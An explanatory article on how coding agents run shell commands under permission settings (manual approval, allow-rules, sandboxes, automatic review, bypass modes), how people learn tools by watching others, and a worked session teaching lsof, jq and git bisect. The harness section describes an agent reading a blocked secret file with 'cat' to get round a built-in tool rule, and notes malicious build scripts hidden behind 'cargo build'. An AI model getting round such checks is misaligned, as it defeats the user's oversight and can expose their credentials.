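# Learning from an AI agent's shell commands, and the risk of approving them unread

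## How a coding agent runs commands and asks permission

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks over many steps. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests and uses the results to choose its next step. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are among the best-known coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, reports that such products have millions of users. An agent does much of its work through the shell, a program that takes lines of text, called shell commands, and starts other programs from them. Each command specifies which program to run, with which options and on what. Many agents show these commands to the user, and some wait for permission before running them.

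Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, a test being a small program that checks whether some other piece of code works. The agent reads the test. Then it stops, and the screen shows this line with a question underneath, asking whether it may run:

```
git log --oneline tests/*.py | head -n 5 > recent.txt
```

The user has never seen this command. They can read it and try to work out what it does, approve it unread, or refuse it. Reading it takes a minute and may teach them something useful, since the command lists the latest changes to the test files, and a recent change is often what broke the test. Approving it unread takes one keystroke and will probably do no harm, but a user who approves commands unread could also approve one that deletes the project.

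### From the model's text to a running program

A language model wrote that line, but a model only produces text, so the program around it, called the harness, runs the command. When the user types a task, the harness sends it to the model along with descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Some tools are built into the harness and cover fixed operations, such as reading, editing or searching a file. The shell tool accepts any command, so agents use it for whatever the built-in tools don't cover.

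Next, the harness checks the call against its rules. It can check a built-in tool quite precisely, because it carries out the operation itself and has the file's name. For a shell command, it can mainly check only the text. Zhong and colleagues count this gap among the causes in 77 of their 290 reports. For example, a rule may stop the agent from reading a secret file with the built-in tool, but the agent can then read it with `cat`, a program that prints a file's contents.

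After the check, the harness runs the command, refuses it, or asks the user for permission. In Copilot CLI, the terminal version of GitHub's coding agent, the user can approve the command once, approve the tool for the rest of the session, or say no and tell the agent what to do differently. Approving the tool for the session covers more than the command in the prompt. In an example from GitHub, a user who does this when asked about `rm ./this-file.txt`, which deletes one file, also approves `rm -rf ./*`, which deletes the contents of the current folder, including subfolders.

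An approved command normally runs with all the powers of the user's own account. GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use* explains that the agent asks permission because a shell command can, like the user, install packages, delete files, push code to a shared repository or contact the network.

When the command finishes, the harness shows its output to the user and sends it back to the model, which writes the next tool call. This is the agent loop, and a long session may repeat it hundreds of times. Small repairs also take several rounds. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes how Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, would stop three times while fixing a single failing test: before running the tests, before editing the source file, and before running the tests again.

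### The parts of a command

The line in the example looks dense, but it reads from left to right and each piece has one job.

`git` is the program, and it keeps the history of a project's files. Large programs divide their work into subcommands, and `log` is the one that lists past changes. Options change how a program behaves and usually begin with one or two hyphens. The option `--oneline` shortens each entry to a single line.

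`tests/*.py` is an argument, the thing the program works on. The asterisk is a wildcard. Before `git` starts, the shell replaces the pattern with the names of all matching files, here every file in the `tests` folder whose name ends in `.py`, the usual ending for Python code. The user sees one short pattern, but the program may receive a few file names or hundreds.

The vertical bar is a pipe, which passes the output of the program on its left to the program on its right. Here that program is `head`, and the option `-n 5` makes it keep only the first five lines. The `>` is a redirection, which sends the result to the file `recent.txt` instead of the screen. The shell creates the file if it doesn't exist, but normally empties an existing one first, without warning.

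The last two parts of this command write, and the rest only reads. A user who recognises `git log` as harmless and stops reading there misses the only part that changes anything. The wildcard also needs checking, because it selects files for `git log` to report on here but would select files to delete if it came after `rm`.

A command's effect is what it changes, reads or sends when it runs, and it depends on more than the command's text. Here it also depends on whether `recent.txt` already exists, which nobody can tell from the prompt.

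### The settings, and which ones are the defaults

Under manual approval, an action runs only after a person approves it. In practice, products relax this rule. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, runs common read-only commands immediately and asks for confirmation before running riskier ones such as `rm`, according to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*.

An allow-rule is a standing permission for matching commands to run without a prompt. In Claude Code, the rule `Bash(npm test)` covers one command that runs a project's tests (Bash is a widely used shell). A rule that covers every command starting with `python` is much broader. It permits practically anything, because `python` will run whatever program the agent writes. When a line chains several commands, VS Code checks each one against the rules and skips the prompt only if all of them match.

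A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes these limits from the approval policy, which sets when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. A command that tries to write outside the permitted folders fails, even if nobody has interpreted it. Inside those folders, a command can still delete a file that the user wanted.

In automatic review, a second model decides in the user's place whether to allow or block each proposed action. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's reviewing model by default blocks commands that download code and immediately run it, and commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. It lets the agent install packages that the project already lists. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Kiro's reviewer can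 also refer unclear cases to the user immediately. These reviewers make mistakes. According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the model can allow a call that the user would have blocked, or the reverse.

Bypass mode runs everything without asking. It is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code, `--yolo` in Codex and Copilot CLI, and Run Everything in Cursor. The remaining protection varies by tool. In Codex, `--yolo` removes both the sandbox and the prompts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. "Allow all" in VS Code removes the prompts but leaves the sandbox on if the user has enabled it.

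These settings can be combined, and the default combination varies by product. In early December 2026, these were the defaults for a new session on the user's own machine:

| Product | Default setting | What still reaches the user | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Automatic review | Actions under an "always ask" rule; prompts after repeated blocks | Anthropic |
| Cursor | Automatic review, with a sandbox for shell commands where possible | Blocked actions that the agent still wants to take | Cursor |
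| Codex | Sandbox, with manual approval at its edge | Commands that need the network or edit files outside the project | OpenAI |
| Copilot in VS Code | Manual approval | Actions that no built-in or user-written rule approves | VS Code |
| Copilot CLI | Manual approval | Actions that can modify the system, unless already allowed | GitHub |
| Kiro | Manual approval | Many actions that no rule covers | Giri and Raina |

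Two of these defaults are only months old, so much of the advice written before the summer of 2026 is out of date. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) still described asking the user as the normal behaviour. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced automatic review as the default for individual and team subscriptions from August 14, and the current documentation extends this to every plan. The Claude Code default applies to interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. Scripted runs and sessions with older models that automatic review does not support start in manual approval. Cursor made automatic review its recommended default on May 29, a week after it removed the "Ask Every Time" setting for new users. Codex, both forms of Copilot and Kiro also offer automatic review, but the user has to choose it.

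Many people had already changed the default permission settings. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Giri and Raina put the corresponding share of sessions for Kiro's terminal version at 13.4% in a sample week. Two people using the same product can therefore see very different numbers of prompts.

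Even with prompts switched on, most actions go through without one. In that same week, Kiro asked before 15.8% of its tool calls. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have prompted the user. The figures measure different things, tool calls in Kiro and actions checked against a sandbox in Codex, but in both products someone who reads only the prompts sees a small part of what the agent does.

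### A lesson and a request for consent

Users can learn from a command on the screen that a tool exists and how to call it. The command can also be a request for their consent. The same command may serve both purposes, but learning from it and deciding whether to approve it require different kinds of reading.

A user who wants to learn from an agent's commands can read them while they run, or later in the session log, the stored record of the agent's messages, commands and their output. They can skip most commands and study the few worth learning from. These are mostly new to them, since seeing a familiar command like `npm test` again teaches them nothing. They want general knowledge, such as what `git log` is for and when else it might help. If they get it slightly wrong, they can find out later with little harm done.

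The user has to decide whether to approve a command before it runs, and has to answer every prompt, even for a command they have approved all week. They only need to judge what the command will do on this machine, in this folder, now. In the example, that doesn't require learning how `git` stores its history, and even someone who knows `git` thoroughly can get it wrong by forgetting that `recent.txt` holds their notes.

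*What Claude Code does in your terminal (and when to pause)* (Galarza, 2026), a guide for people new to the terminal, describes the user as a supervisor who does not need to memorise commands but must recognise when to question one. It names three patterns to pause on: `rm -rf`; `sudo`, which usually runs a command with an administrator's powers; and `curl` piped into `bash`, which downloads a script and runs it at once. Knowing these patterns gives a lot of protection, but only where the danger is visible in the command's text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, the standard command for building a program in the Rust language. If a package that the project depends on is malicious, its build script can read the user's SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and alter the shell's settings. The permission prompt shows only `cargo build`, so even a user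 who knows exactly what the command is for cannot tell from the prompt what they are consenting to.

Under automatic review or inside a sandbox, the agent doesn't ask the user to approve most commands. The user can still learn from them, but has to look for them. In VS Code this takes an extra click, because the editor collapses the details of tool calls by default. VS Code's *Use tools with agents* advises users to expand a call to inspect it and its output. Manual approval shows the user the command while the agent waits, but in Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a plainly dangerous one.

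## How people discover tools by watching others work

A user who stops to read `git log --oneline` may learn an option they would never have looked up. Brown, Middleton and colleagues (2017), in *How Software Users Recommend Tools to Each Other*, point out that documentation and web searches depend on a person already thinking there may be a better way. Researchers therefore distinguish findability, which is how quickly people can locate a function they know about, from awareness, which is how much of what is available they know about at all. Murphy-Hill and Murphy (2010), in *Peer Interaction Effectively, yet Infrequently, Enables Programmers to Discover New Tools*, build on this distinction and define a discovery as someone learning of a tool they did not know about. A tool can be a whole program or a single command inside one.

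Most people know only a small part of the software they use every day. Murphy-Hill's *The Future of Social Learning in Software Engineering* cites usage data from Eclipse, a program for writing code that offered more than 1,100 commands. The average developer used 42 of them. Developers were missing useful commands. Open Resource, which opens a file after a few keystrokes, came first in a popular list of Eclipse shortcuts, but 12% of the more than 120,000 people who used Eclipse in May 2009 used it. Murphy-Hill calls the obstacle the discoverability barrier. Some developers look for a tool and can't find it, while others never look because they don't realise they have a problem a tool could solve.

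Tools are harder to discover in a shell. An Eclipse user can at least open the menus to see what tools are available, but a shell shows only an empty prompt.

### Interviews with 18 programmers

Murphy-Hill and Murphy interviewed 18 people who programmed at work and had 3 to 32 years of experience. Sixteen of them came from a list of volunteers at an open-source conference. The researchers first asked each person to pick three programming tools and explain how they had come across them. They then read out seven ways of discovering a tool and asked which two were the most effective, meaning most likely to make the person use the tool again. They revealed their interest in learning from colleagues only after these questions.

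Two of the seven ways people discover tools involve a colleague. In peer observation, the learner watches a colleague use an unfamiliar tool and has to notice the tool. In peer recommendation, a colleague watches the learner work, notices that the learner lacks a tool, and suggests it.

One interviewee, whom the researchers call FEZ, was sharing a text editor over the network with another, HAL, when some of the text moved. FEZ asked by instant message what HAL had just done, and HAL replied with two keystrokes, `d%`. FEZ objected that more text had gone than he expected, and HAL explained that the command searches ahead for the next opening bracket and then goes on to the matching closing one. The exchange took about a minute. FEZ had to ask because he needed to understand both the cause and the effect, and his screen had shown only the effect.

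In peer recommendation, the person watching knows the tool and suggests it to the person working. A colleague at GUS's desk saw him repeatedly run the same update and commit commands, and told him about a single synchronize command. People were more careful about recommending a tool than about asking about one. Learners almost always interrupted at once to ask, but HAL described watching a colleague for a while before suggesting anything, because people may be comfortable with the way they work. The researchers suggest that programmers may find it easier to admit ignorance than to display expertise.

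Twelve of the 18 named peer observation among the most effective ways to discover a tool, and nine named peer recommendation. No more than five named any other way. The reason they gave most often was that they took a tool seriously if a colleague they respected had done well with it. They also liked seeing the tool solve a real problem, and FEZ found it easier to remember a tool together with the occasion on which he had seen it. Yet when the same people recalled how they had found particular tools, only eight of their 36 stories involved a colleague.

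### What people wrote in their diaries

Murphy-Hill, Lee and colleagues (2015) added a diary study to the interviews in *How Do Users Discover New Tools in Software Development and Beyond?* because people don't reliably remember how often small things happen. They recruited 76 people in British Columbia: 51 students on work placements and 25 other workers, including librarians and bookkeepers. They asked each person to report every tool they discovered at work for one week. The participants filed 156 reports, 45 of which described a discovery made purely by chance. The table compares those 45 with the answers from the interviews.

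| Way of discovering a tool | Stories in the interviews (36) | Interviewees who rated it most effective (of 18) | Chance discoveries in the diaries (45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a program's own interface | 10 | 3 | 31 |
| Tutorial | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Peer observation | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Discussion thread | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Written description | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Twitter or news feed | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Peer recommendation | 1 | 9 | 8 |

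Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate from the diaries that an average user discovers a tool through peer recommendation about once every two months and through peer observation about once every eight months. These figures are rough because they are based on eight discoveries by recommendation and two by observation, and they assume that people reported every discovery.

The diaries do not confirm that colleagues are the best source. Computer science students and software developers tended to rank exploring the interface highest, while students of other subjects tended to favour colleagues. Six weeks later, people were frequently using 7 of the 13 tools they had found by exploring. Of the 6 they had learned about from colleagues, they were using 5 occasionally and none frequently. These numbers are far too small to reverse the interview result, and the researchers suspect that the two groups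 understood "effective" differently. Still, the claim that watching a colleague is the best way to learn about tools is based on the opinions of 18 people, most of them volunteers from one conference. There is better evidence that people seldom learn about tools this way, because both studies found it.

People rarely discover tools by watching each other work. Murphy-Hill attributes this mainly to distance, since developers who work in different places or at different hours don't see each other's screens. The interviewees gave other reasons. Two people with different editors have fewer tools to share, and two who have worked side by side for years have already shared most of theirs. Deadlines discourage questions, and some companies dictate which tools to use. One interviewee didn't feel right billing clients for time spent learning about tools, and another described a "developer inertia"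 in which people see no need for a new tool because they have managed without it.

When people do share a screen, they often suggest tools to each other. Brown and colleagues had 13 pairs of people analyse data about the Titanic's passengers, with each pair sharing one computer, and counted 142 tool suggestions, about 11 per pair. Some were for things as ordinary as the keyboard shortcut for pasting, so not all of them were discoveries, but the count supports the idea that people mostly lack the opportunity to suggest tools to each other.

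In the same experiment, people went on to use the tool after 61% of the suggestions to which they were receptive and 23% of those to which they were not. Being receptive meant showing interest or already knowing the program. Politeness and persuasiveness made no significant difference. The researchers judged receptiveness partly from the person's reply, so some of the gap reflects people who declined a suggestion and then didn't use the tool. Learners also had no further chance to use the tool during the session in 32 of the 53 cases of peer observation.

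### Over-the-shoulder learning

In *Over the Shoulder Learning*, Twidale (2005) studied a related practice, in which colleagues informally help each other use a program to finish a particular piece of work. The learner usually knows what they are stuck on and asks for help. Peer observation, by contrast, is a kind of incidental learning (picking up knowledge as a by-product of other work), and the learner does not expect it.

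Someone helping a colleague can easily end up learning from them. Twidale, Wang and Hinn (2005), in *CSC*, describe a designer, Jared, who asked his colleague Sue for help. When she wanted to see the specifications, he brought them up with a function she had never used. She asked how he had done it, and he repeated the steps more slowly, describing them as he went. Sue said she would use the function herself.

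Such help works when the helper knows the other person's situation. *Using studies of collaborative activity in physical environments* (Twidale and Nichols, 1998) describes a filmed office of five people, where workers often preferred to ask a nearby colleague instead of the organisation's systems expert. The expert may answer the technical question but miss the work problem behind it, while a colleague can see that someone who asks how to do X would be better off doing Y. Helpers also talked a great deal, jumping between what to do, how to do it and how it fitted the office's work, and the learner could lose track. Twidale and Nichols proposed recording these episodes so that the learner could go back to them.

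Shell commands suit this kind of learning because they are text. Twidale discusses how hard it is to talk about actions in a graphical interface. Murphy-Hill and colleagues observe that a teacher using Eclipse may have to say "click here, then here, then here", whereas the same lesson in a text-based editor is a few short commands. In a 2007 talk also called *Over The Shoulder Learning*, Twidale included Unix, the family of operating systems that shaped the modern shell, among the interfaces that lend themselves to learning from others. Someone watching a shell command can see and copy what to type, whereas FEZ saw text move and had to ask for the keystrokes.

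### A colleague and an agent compared

A coding agent removes several obstacles that make peer observation rare. It works wherever its user works, at any hour, and its commands stay in the session log. Murphy-Hill proposed overcoming distance with software that would continuously record developers' screens and send colleagues short clips of tools they didn't know. He expected privacy to be the main difficulty, since few people want colleagues to watch recordings of their work. This is hardly a problem with an agent, because the user is watching work done on their own project.

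Murphy-Hill also lists nine principles for judging techniques that help developers learn from one another's work. Recording the work and learning from it should both take little effort. The technique should also preserve privacy, reach the people who would benefit most, earn trust, give a reason for each recommendation, make feedback easy, work without a large community and cover many kinds of knowledge. An agent does well on recording, privacy and community, for the reasons above. It can also give reasons and take feedback, since the user can ask why it chose a command and say that the answer didn't help. Relevance, targeting, pace and trust are harder questions.

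An agent runs its commands on the user's own task and files. Several interviewees valued this kind of relevance in a colleague's demonstration, and professional tutorials often lack it. But using an agent also takes away other ways of learning. At least 87 of the 156 discoveries in the diaries came from people who had a problem and went looking for a tool to solve it. A person who hands the problem to an agent doesn't go looking, and if they hand over the next task too, they may not practise the tool either. Some of what they learn by watching the commands may therefore only replace what they would have learned without the agent.

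Users can question an agent without embarrassment, but this may matter less than one would expect. The interviewees described learners who asked straight away, sometimes rudely, though people who volunteer for an interview about learning may be unusually willing to admit ignorance. The bigger advantage is probably that asking an agent takes up nobody else's time. Users still have to ask, though, and Brown and colleagues counted only nine times when someone asked the partner sitting next to them for a tool suggestion, compared with 142 suggestions that came up unasked.

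A colleague's clearest advantage over an agent is being able to pick out what the user would benefit from learning. GUS's colleague had seen him run the same commands repeatedly and knew what he was missing. An agent that does all the typing gets no information about how its user would have done the job. It shows familiar and unfamiliar commands the same way, so the user has to pick out the new ones. Watching an agent therefore provides peer observation but not peer recommendation, which was four times as common in the diaries. Users can narrow the gap by telling the agent what they already know, though they have no way to list tools they have never heard of.

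People can slow down for someone who is watching them work. FEZ told HAL to hold on, and Jared repeated his steps slowly for Sue. An agent normally starts its next command as soon as the last one finishes, so a person who stops to study one command falls behind. A permission prompt makes the agent wait, but the user must also decide then whether to approve the command. Users who go back to the session log can read it at their own pace, much as Twidale and Nichols hoped a recording would allow.

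An agent's choice of tools also differs from a colleague's. The tools that interviewees had taught or learned through peer observation included editor shortcuts, a browser add-on for finding faults in web pages, screen sharing, and `sed` and `awk`, two programs that transform text. Agents use `sed` and `awk` very often, but they have little reason to use shortcuts that save typing, so someone who learns only from an agent will miss much of what makes an experienced colleague quick.

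A tool can also suit the model better than the person. Murphy-Hill describes trust in a peer as being able to judge quickly whether a tool is relevant by comparing the peer's working style with one's own. That comparison is much less informative with a model, which can readily use long options that a person would find tedious or forget from one month to the next. One interviewee, asked about software that recommends tools, bet that it would pick better ones than a colleague would, but said he wouldn't necessarily trust it more.

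### Developers' own accounts

Some developers have written about learning from agents in this way. Their accounts are anecdotes from people who like tools enough to write about them, so readers can't tell from them how common such learning is or whether it lasts. Experiments on AI use and skill address these questions more directly.

Dahlgren's *Building a CLI coding gym* gives the fullest argument for learning about tools by watching others work. Beginners can't search for the right shell commands because those commands are "unknown unknowns". Dahlgren calls the missing skill terminal fluency, which means knowing at once which command to run and how to write it. This knowledge is tacit and hard to teach in words, so people learn it best as apprentices, working beside an expert who explains their reasoning. A language model might fill that role for someone without such an expert.

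Dahlgren gives three reasons to learn terminal commands even though an agent can type them. First, experienced developers work much faster than beginners who have the same agent, and Dahlgren, who doesn't claim to be a senior developer, thinks terminal skills are a crucial part of why. Second, it is safer. Dahlgren worries more about someone mindlessly accepting `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on the machine, than about agents planting backdoors in code. Third, it is more fun. Dahlgren compares watching an agent without understanding its commands to watching chess without knowing the common strategies.

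The argument's weak point is that a master explains things to an apprentice, while an agent mostly just runs the next command. Dahlgren seems to recognise this, and wrote a program, Terminal Tutor, that makes Claude Code explain every command. After using it on research projects for a week, Dahlgren reported learning more, though commands were slightly slower and the work took more effort. This was a short trial by the program's own author, and the benefit may have come more from the explanations than from seeing the commands.

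*Supercharging Claude Code with the Right (CLI) Tools* (Batsov, 2026) describes discovering tools by asking an agent. In February 2026, Batsov asked Claude Code which command-line tools would be most valuable to install for it, apart from those it already had. It listed ten, including some that Batsov, an experienced developer, had never heard of. Among these were `sd`, which replaces text, and `yq`, which reads and edits a common type of configuration file. Batsov would probably not have found them by watching the agent work, because an agent usually uses the programs already on the machine.

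The answer also shows that the tools most useful to a model may not be the most useful to a person. Claude Code ranked the ten by how useful they would be to an AI coding assistant. It put `ast-grep`, which searches code by its structure, first and `delta`, which highlights changes for whoever reviews them, last. Batsov remarked that `delta` mostly benefits the human, and that this is arguably where it matters most. Batsov also learned from a warning during installation that another of the ten, `comby`, was deprecated, which a colleague who used it every day might have mentioned.

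Udell (2026), in *What is the terminal?*, recommends skipping the course on `git` and watching how agents use it instead. He also lists 59 commands that agents ran for him over a few days, from everyday ones such as `ls`, which lists files, to more obscure ones such as `nl`, which numbers the lines of a file, and `paste`, which joins files side by side. Few colleagues would use that many in a week. But neither Udell nor Dahlgren names a tool that they themselves learned this way.

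Udell also describes people for whom this didn't work. He sat several non-programmers in front of Claude Code, with the agent's terminal on the left of the screen and the app it was building on the right. They were delighted to ask for features and see them appear, but did not enjoy trying to make sense of the terminal. Udell later built Bram, a program that lets people like them work with the agent with the terminal closed.

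## Learning from an agent's commands: a worked session

At least one developer has reported learning about features from an agent's commands. *Migrating a Claude Code skill from WebFetch to the new CircleCI CLI* (Richardson, 2026) describes how Richardson, a software architect, asked Claude Code to rewrite some instructions for a new command-line program from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code. The agent ran `circleci --help`, which lists the program's subcommands, then `circleci run --help`, `circleci job --help` and so on. It found `--condensed`, an option that removes repetitive lines from the output, and `circleci testresult list`, a shortcut for seeing a job's failed tests. Richardson hadn't known the option existed and hadn't thought to ask for the shortcut. Claude Code also wrote the first draft of the post, so this is partly the agent's own account.

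The following session is invented and has a less experienced user. The commands in it are real, and the explanations follow the programs' manuals.

The user has a small web application that retries failed requests. It should try five times before giving up, but a test now fails because the application gives up after three. The user asks a coding agent to find out when this started and fix it. Over the next few minutes, the agent uses four commands the user has never seen.

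### Finding the program that holds a port

The agent tries to start the application, but another program is already using port 3000. A port is a number that directs network traffic to one program on a machine, and web applications under development often use 3000. The agent runs:

```
lsof -nP -i :3000
```

The name `lsof` is short for "list open files". It can show which ports are in use because Unix-like systems treat a network connection as an open file. According to the manual, *lsof(8)*, `-i` selects network connections, and the text after it can give an IP version, a protocol, a host and a port, in that order. The agent gives only the port, which still needs the colon before it. The options `-n` and `-P`, which share one hyphen here, keep addresses and ports as numbers. Without `-P`, lsof may print the name of a service instead of 3000.

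The output shows that a process (a running program) called `node`, with process ID 48213, is using the port. This process is an old copy of the application that the user forgot to stop. Without `lsof`, the user would probably have closed terminal windows one after another, restarted the computer, or moved the application to port 3001 and left the old copy running.

`lsof` is also useful when a computer won't eject a USB drive. Running it with the drive's path lists the programs that still have files open there. If a command has two conditions, lsof joins them with "or", so `lsof -p 48213 -i :3000` lists everything the process has open plus everything on port 3000, not just that process's connections on the port, as people would probably expect. lsof's *Options*, a short guide from the project, explains that adding `-a` changes this to "and".

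### Picking the failed tests out of a file

With the port free, the agent runs the tests and saves the results as JSON, a text format that stores data in lists and named fields. The file covers 400 tests. Cut down to two, it looks like this:

```
{
  "tests": [
    {
      "name": "loads the home page",
      "status": "passed"
    },
    {
      "name": "retries five times",
      "status": "failed"
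    }
  ]
}
```

The agent then runs `jq`, a program for reading and reshaping JSON:

```
jq -r '.tests[] | select(.status == "failed") | .name' results.json
```

Everything between the single quotes is a small program in jq's language. The jq manual advises always quoting the program, because the shell would otherwise interpret many of the characters jq uses. The vertical bars inside the quotes are therefore jq's pipes, though they work much like the shell's.

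`.tests` gets the list, and the square brackets after it pass on its items one at a time. According to R Documentation's *select {jqr}*, which describes the R version of the function, `select` passes an item through unchanged if the condition is true and outputs nothing if it is false. `.name` keeps only the name, and `-r` prints it without quotation marks. With the short file above, `select` receives two items and passes on one, so the screen shows `retries five times`.

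The user would otherwise have opened the file in an editor, searched for "failed" and looked at the line above each match, which becomes tedious when there are thirty failures instead of one.

The same pattern appears wherever a program produces JSON. One of the CircleCI commands that Richardson adopted contains the filter `.steps[] | select(.exit_code != 0)`, which finds the failed step in a build. Only the fields and the condition differ. *Toolbox*, a set of UT Austin course slides, lists four uses of jq that cover almost everything an agent does with JSON: filtering like this, building new JSON, turning fields into columns, and testing whether a condition holds.

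Misspelling a field name is a common mistake. If the user types `.state` where the file has `.status`, jq treats the missing field as null, so the condition is never true and the command prints nothing, just as it would after a clean test run.

### Searching a project's history for a word

The failed test depends on a setting called `retry_limit`, so the agent looks for it in the project's history:

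```
git log -S 'retry_limit' --oneline
```

Only `-S` is new here. Git calls each recorded set of changes a commit, and `-S` limits the list to commits that changed how many times a piece of text appears. In an example from Git's online book, searching Git's own source code for the constant `ZLIB_BUF_MAX` returns two commits, one that introduced it and one that modified it.

In the session, the command returns one line, for the commit that added the setting two years ago. That commit can't be the cause, because the test passed last month.

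Without `-S`, the user could have searched the current files, which would show where the setting is but not when it was added. They could also have scrolled through the history, hoping for a helpful commit message. The option is even more useful for finding deleted text, such as a function or a paragraph of documentation that someone removed last year, because a search of the current files would miss it.

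### Finding the commit that broke the test

The agent still doesn't know which commit caused the failure. It does know that the test passed in version 1.4 and fails now, and that 1,000 commits lie between the two. It writes a short script and runs three commands:

```
git bisect start HEAD v1.4 --
git bisect run sh ~/check-retry.sh
git bisect reset
```

`git bisect` performs a binary search. It tests a commit in the middle of the range. If that commit is good, the fault came later, and if it is bad, the fault was already there, so each test rules out about half the remaining commits. Searching *n* commits takes about log₂ *n* tests. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, 1,000 commits need about ten tests, and 2,000 need one more. At a minute per test, the agent can search 1,000 commits in about ten minutes, while testing every one would take almost 17 hours.

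The first line sets the range. `HEAD` is the current commit, which is bad, and `v1.4` is the good one. File paths could follow the two hyphens, to limit the search to commits that touched those files. In the second line, `sh` runs the script, and `~` stands for the user's home folder. The script has two lines:

```
npm run build || exit 125
node ~/retry-test.js
```

When a program finishes, it returns a number called an exit code, and 0 means success. According to Git's manual, `git bisect run` marks a commit as good if the script returns 0 and as bad if it returns anything from 1 to 127, except 125, which skips the commit. Any other code stops the search. The double bar (`||`) in the script runs the command after it only if the one before it fails, so the search skips a version that won't build instead of marking it as bad. If the build succeeds, the script returns the test's exit code.

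The script is in the home folder because `git bisect` replaces the project's files with older versions at every step. According to the manual, test scripts are safer outside the project for this reason. Afterwards, `git bisect reset` returns the project to the version it was on before. Someone who copies only the first two lines will be left with an old version of the project and may think they have lost a month's work.

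The search ends at a commit called "tidy configuration", which changed `retry_limit = 5` to `retry_limit = 3`. The agent changes it back and the test passes. Without the agent, the user would probably have read through recent commits and guessed which one broke the test.

The method can also find changes other than faults. Git's manual suggests using it to find the commit that fixed a bug or made a program faster, and lets users replace "good" and "bad" with their own words. The same halving helps outside Git, for example when one of thirty browser extensions is breaking a web page. The method needs a reliable test. If the test sometimes fails for no reason, one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half and wastes every later step. A user who marks a commit wrongly can print the answers so far with `git bisect log`, save them to a file, delete the mistake and replay the rest.

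### From noticing a command to using it

After reading these explanations, the user would recognise the four commands but probably couldn't type them a week later. To learn a command well enough to remember it, they can predict its output, look up each option, run it on harmless data, change one part, and use it later from memory. Each step exposes a different kind of misunderstanding, though it would take experiments to show whether the learning lasts.

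This takes perhaps fifteen minutes, so it is worth doing for only a few commands. The user may need `lsof` twice a year, so they only need to know that it exists and ask an agent for it. They choose to study `git log -S` because they often wonder when something entered the project.

The user first predicts the command's output, reading the session log but stopping before the result. They expect `git log -S 'retry_limit'` to list every commit that touched the setting, perhaps four or five, but it lists only one. Without a prediction, they would have found one line reasonable. Now they know that they have misunderstood something, probably `-S`.

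Next they look up the options. `git log --help` opens the manual, and most programs have something similar, which is how Claude Code learned to use the CircleCI program. Git's *diff options* says that `-S` finds differences that change the number of times the text occurs. Changing `retry_limit = 5` to `retry_limit = 3` still leaves one occurrence of `retry_limit`, so the search misses the commit that broke the test.

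The `ZLIB_BUF_MAX` example is consistent with this, even though its second commit modified a constant that already existed. A later version of the file has the old definition as a comment, with the new one below it. The added occurrence of the name changed the count.

The third step is to run the command on harmless data. `git log` only reads, so the real project would be safe, but in a scratch project the user knows the right answer beforehand. These lines make one with two commits:

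```
mkdir /tmp/scratch && cd /tmp/scratch && git init
echo 'retry_limit = 5' > config.txt
git add config.txt && git commit -m 'add limit'
echo 'retry_limit = 3' > config.txt
git commit -am 'lower limit'
git log -S 'retry_limit' --oneline
```

The first line creates a folder, moves into it and starts an empty history there. `echo` with a redirection writes a line of text to a file, and `git commit` records the result. The last line lists only "add limit", as the manual's description implies.

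A learner can test a command that changes files by running it on a copy of them, or by previewing the changes if the program allows it. `sd`, the text-replacing program that Batsov found through an agent, changes files as soon as it runs. UT Austin's slides recommend running it with `-p` first, which prints the changes without making them.

Then the user changes one part and leaves everything else alone, so that any difference in the output must come from that part. They replace `-S` with `-G`, which finds commits where an added or removed line matches a pattern:

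```
git log -G 'retry_limit' --oneline
```

This lists both commits. `-S 'retry_limit = 5'` also lists both, because the first commit adds the longer text and the second removes it. The `-L` option shows every change to one function or range of lines.

The experiment also shows the user that the agent could have found the bad commit faster. With `-G`, it would have seen the commit in a short list within seconds, without the ten rounds of building and testing that `git bisect` took. `git bisect` is the better choice when nobody knows what text to search for.

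The last step is to recall the command the next time it is needed. A week later, the user wants to know when a sentence about refunds disappeared from the website. They try to type `git log -S` with part of the sentence from memory, and check the manual only if that fails. They have to choose to do this, because an agent would produce the command at once.

### Habits that suit a model and not a person

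The commands in the session are tidier than many that agents run. In practice, the first one might look like this:

```
lsof -i :3000 2>/dev/null | head -3 || true
```

Each addition can make sense for an agent, but a person who copies the line also picks up three ways of losing information.

`head -3` keeps the first three lines. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and long output fills that space and costs money. CircleCI's `--condensed` option exists for this reason, and Richardson recommends that other tools offer something similar, since a vendor knows better than its users which lines are noise. `head` cuts by line count, regardless of what the lines contain. The first line of lsof's output is column headings, so only two connections remain, and the one that matters may be the third. A person can scroll, and loses nothing by leaving out `head`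 or using `less`, which shows long output a page at a time.

`2>/dev/null` discards error messages. Programs write errors to a separate stream from normal output, `2>` redirects that stream, and `/dev/null` discards whatever it receives. This keeps harmless warnings out of the model's context, but it can also hide an error that matters. Suppose the user adds it to the jq command and the test run never created `results.json`. The user won't see jq's error about the missing file, and the blank screen will look as if no test has failed.

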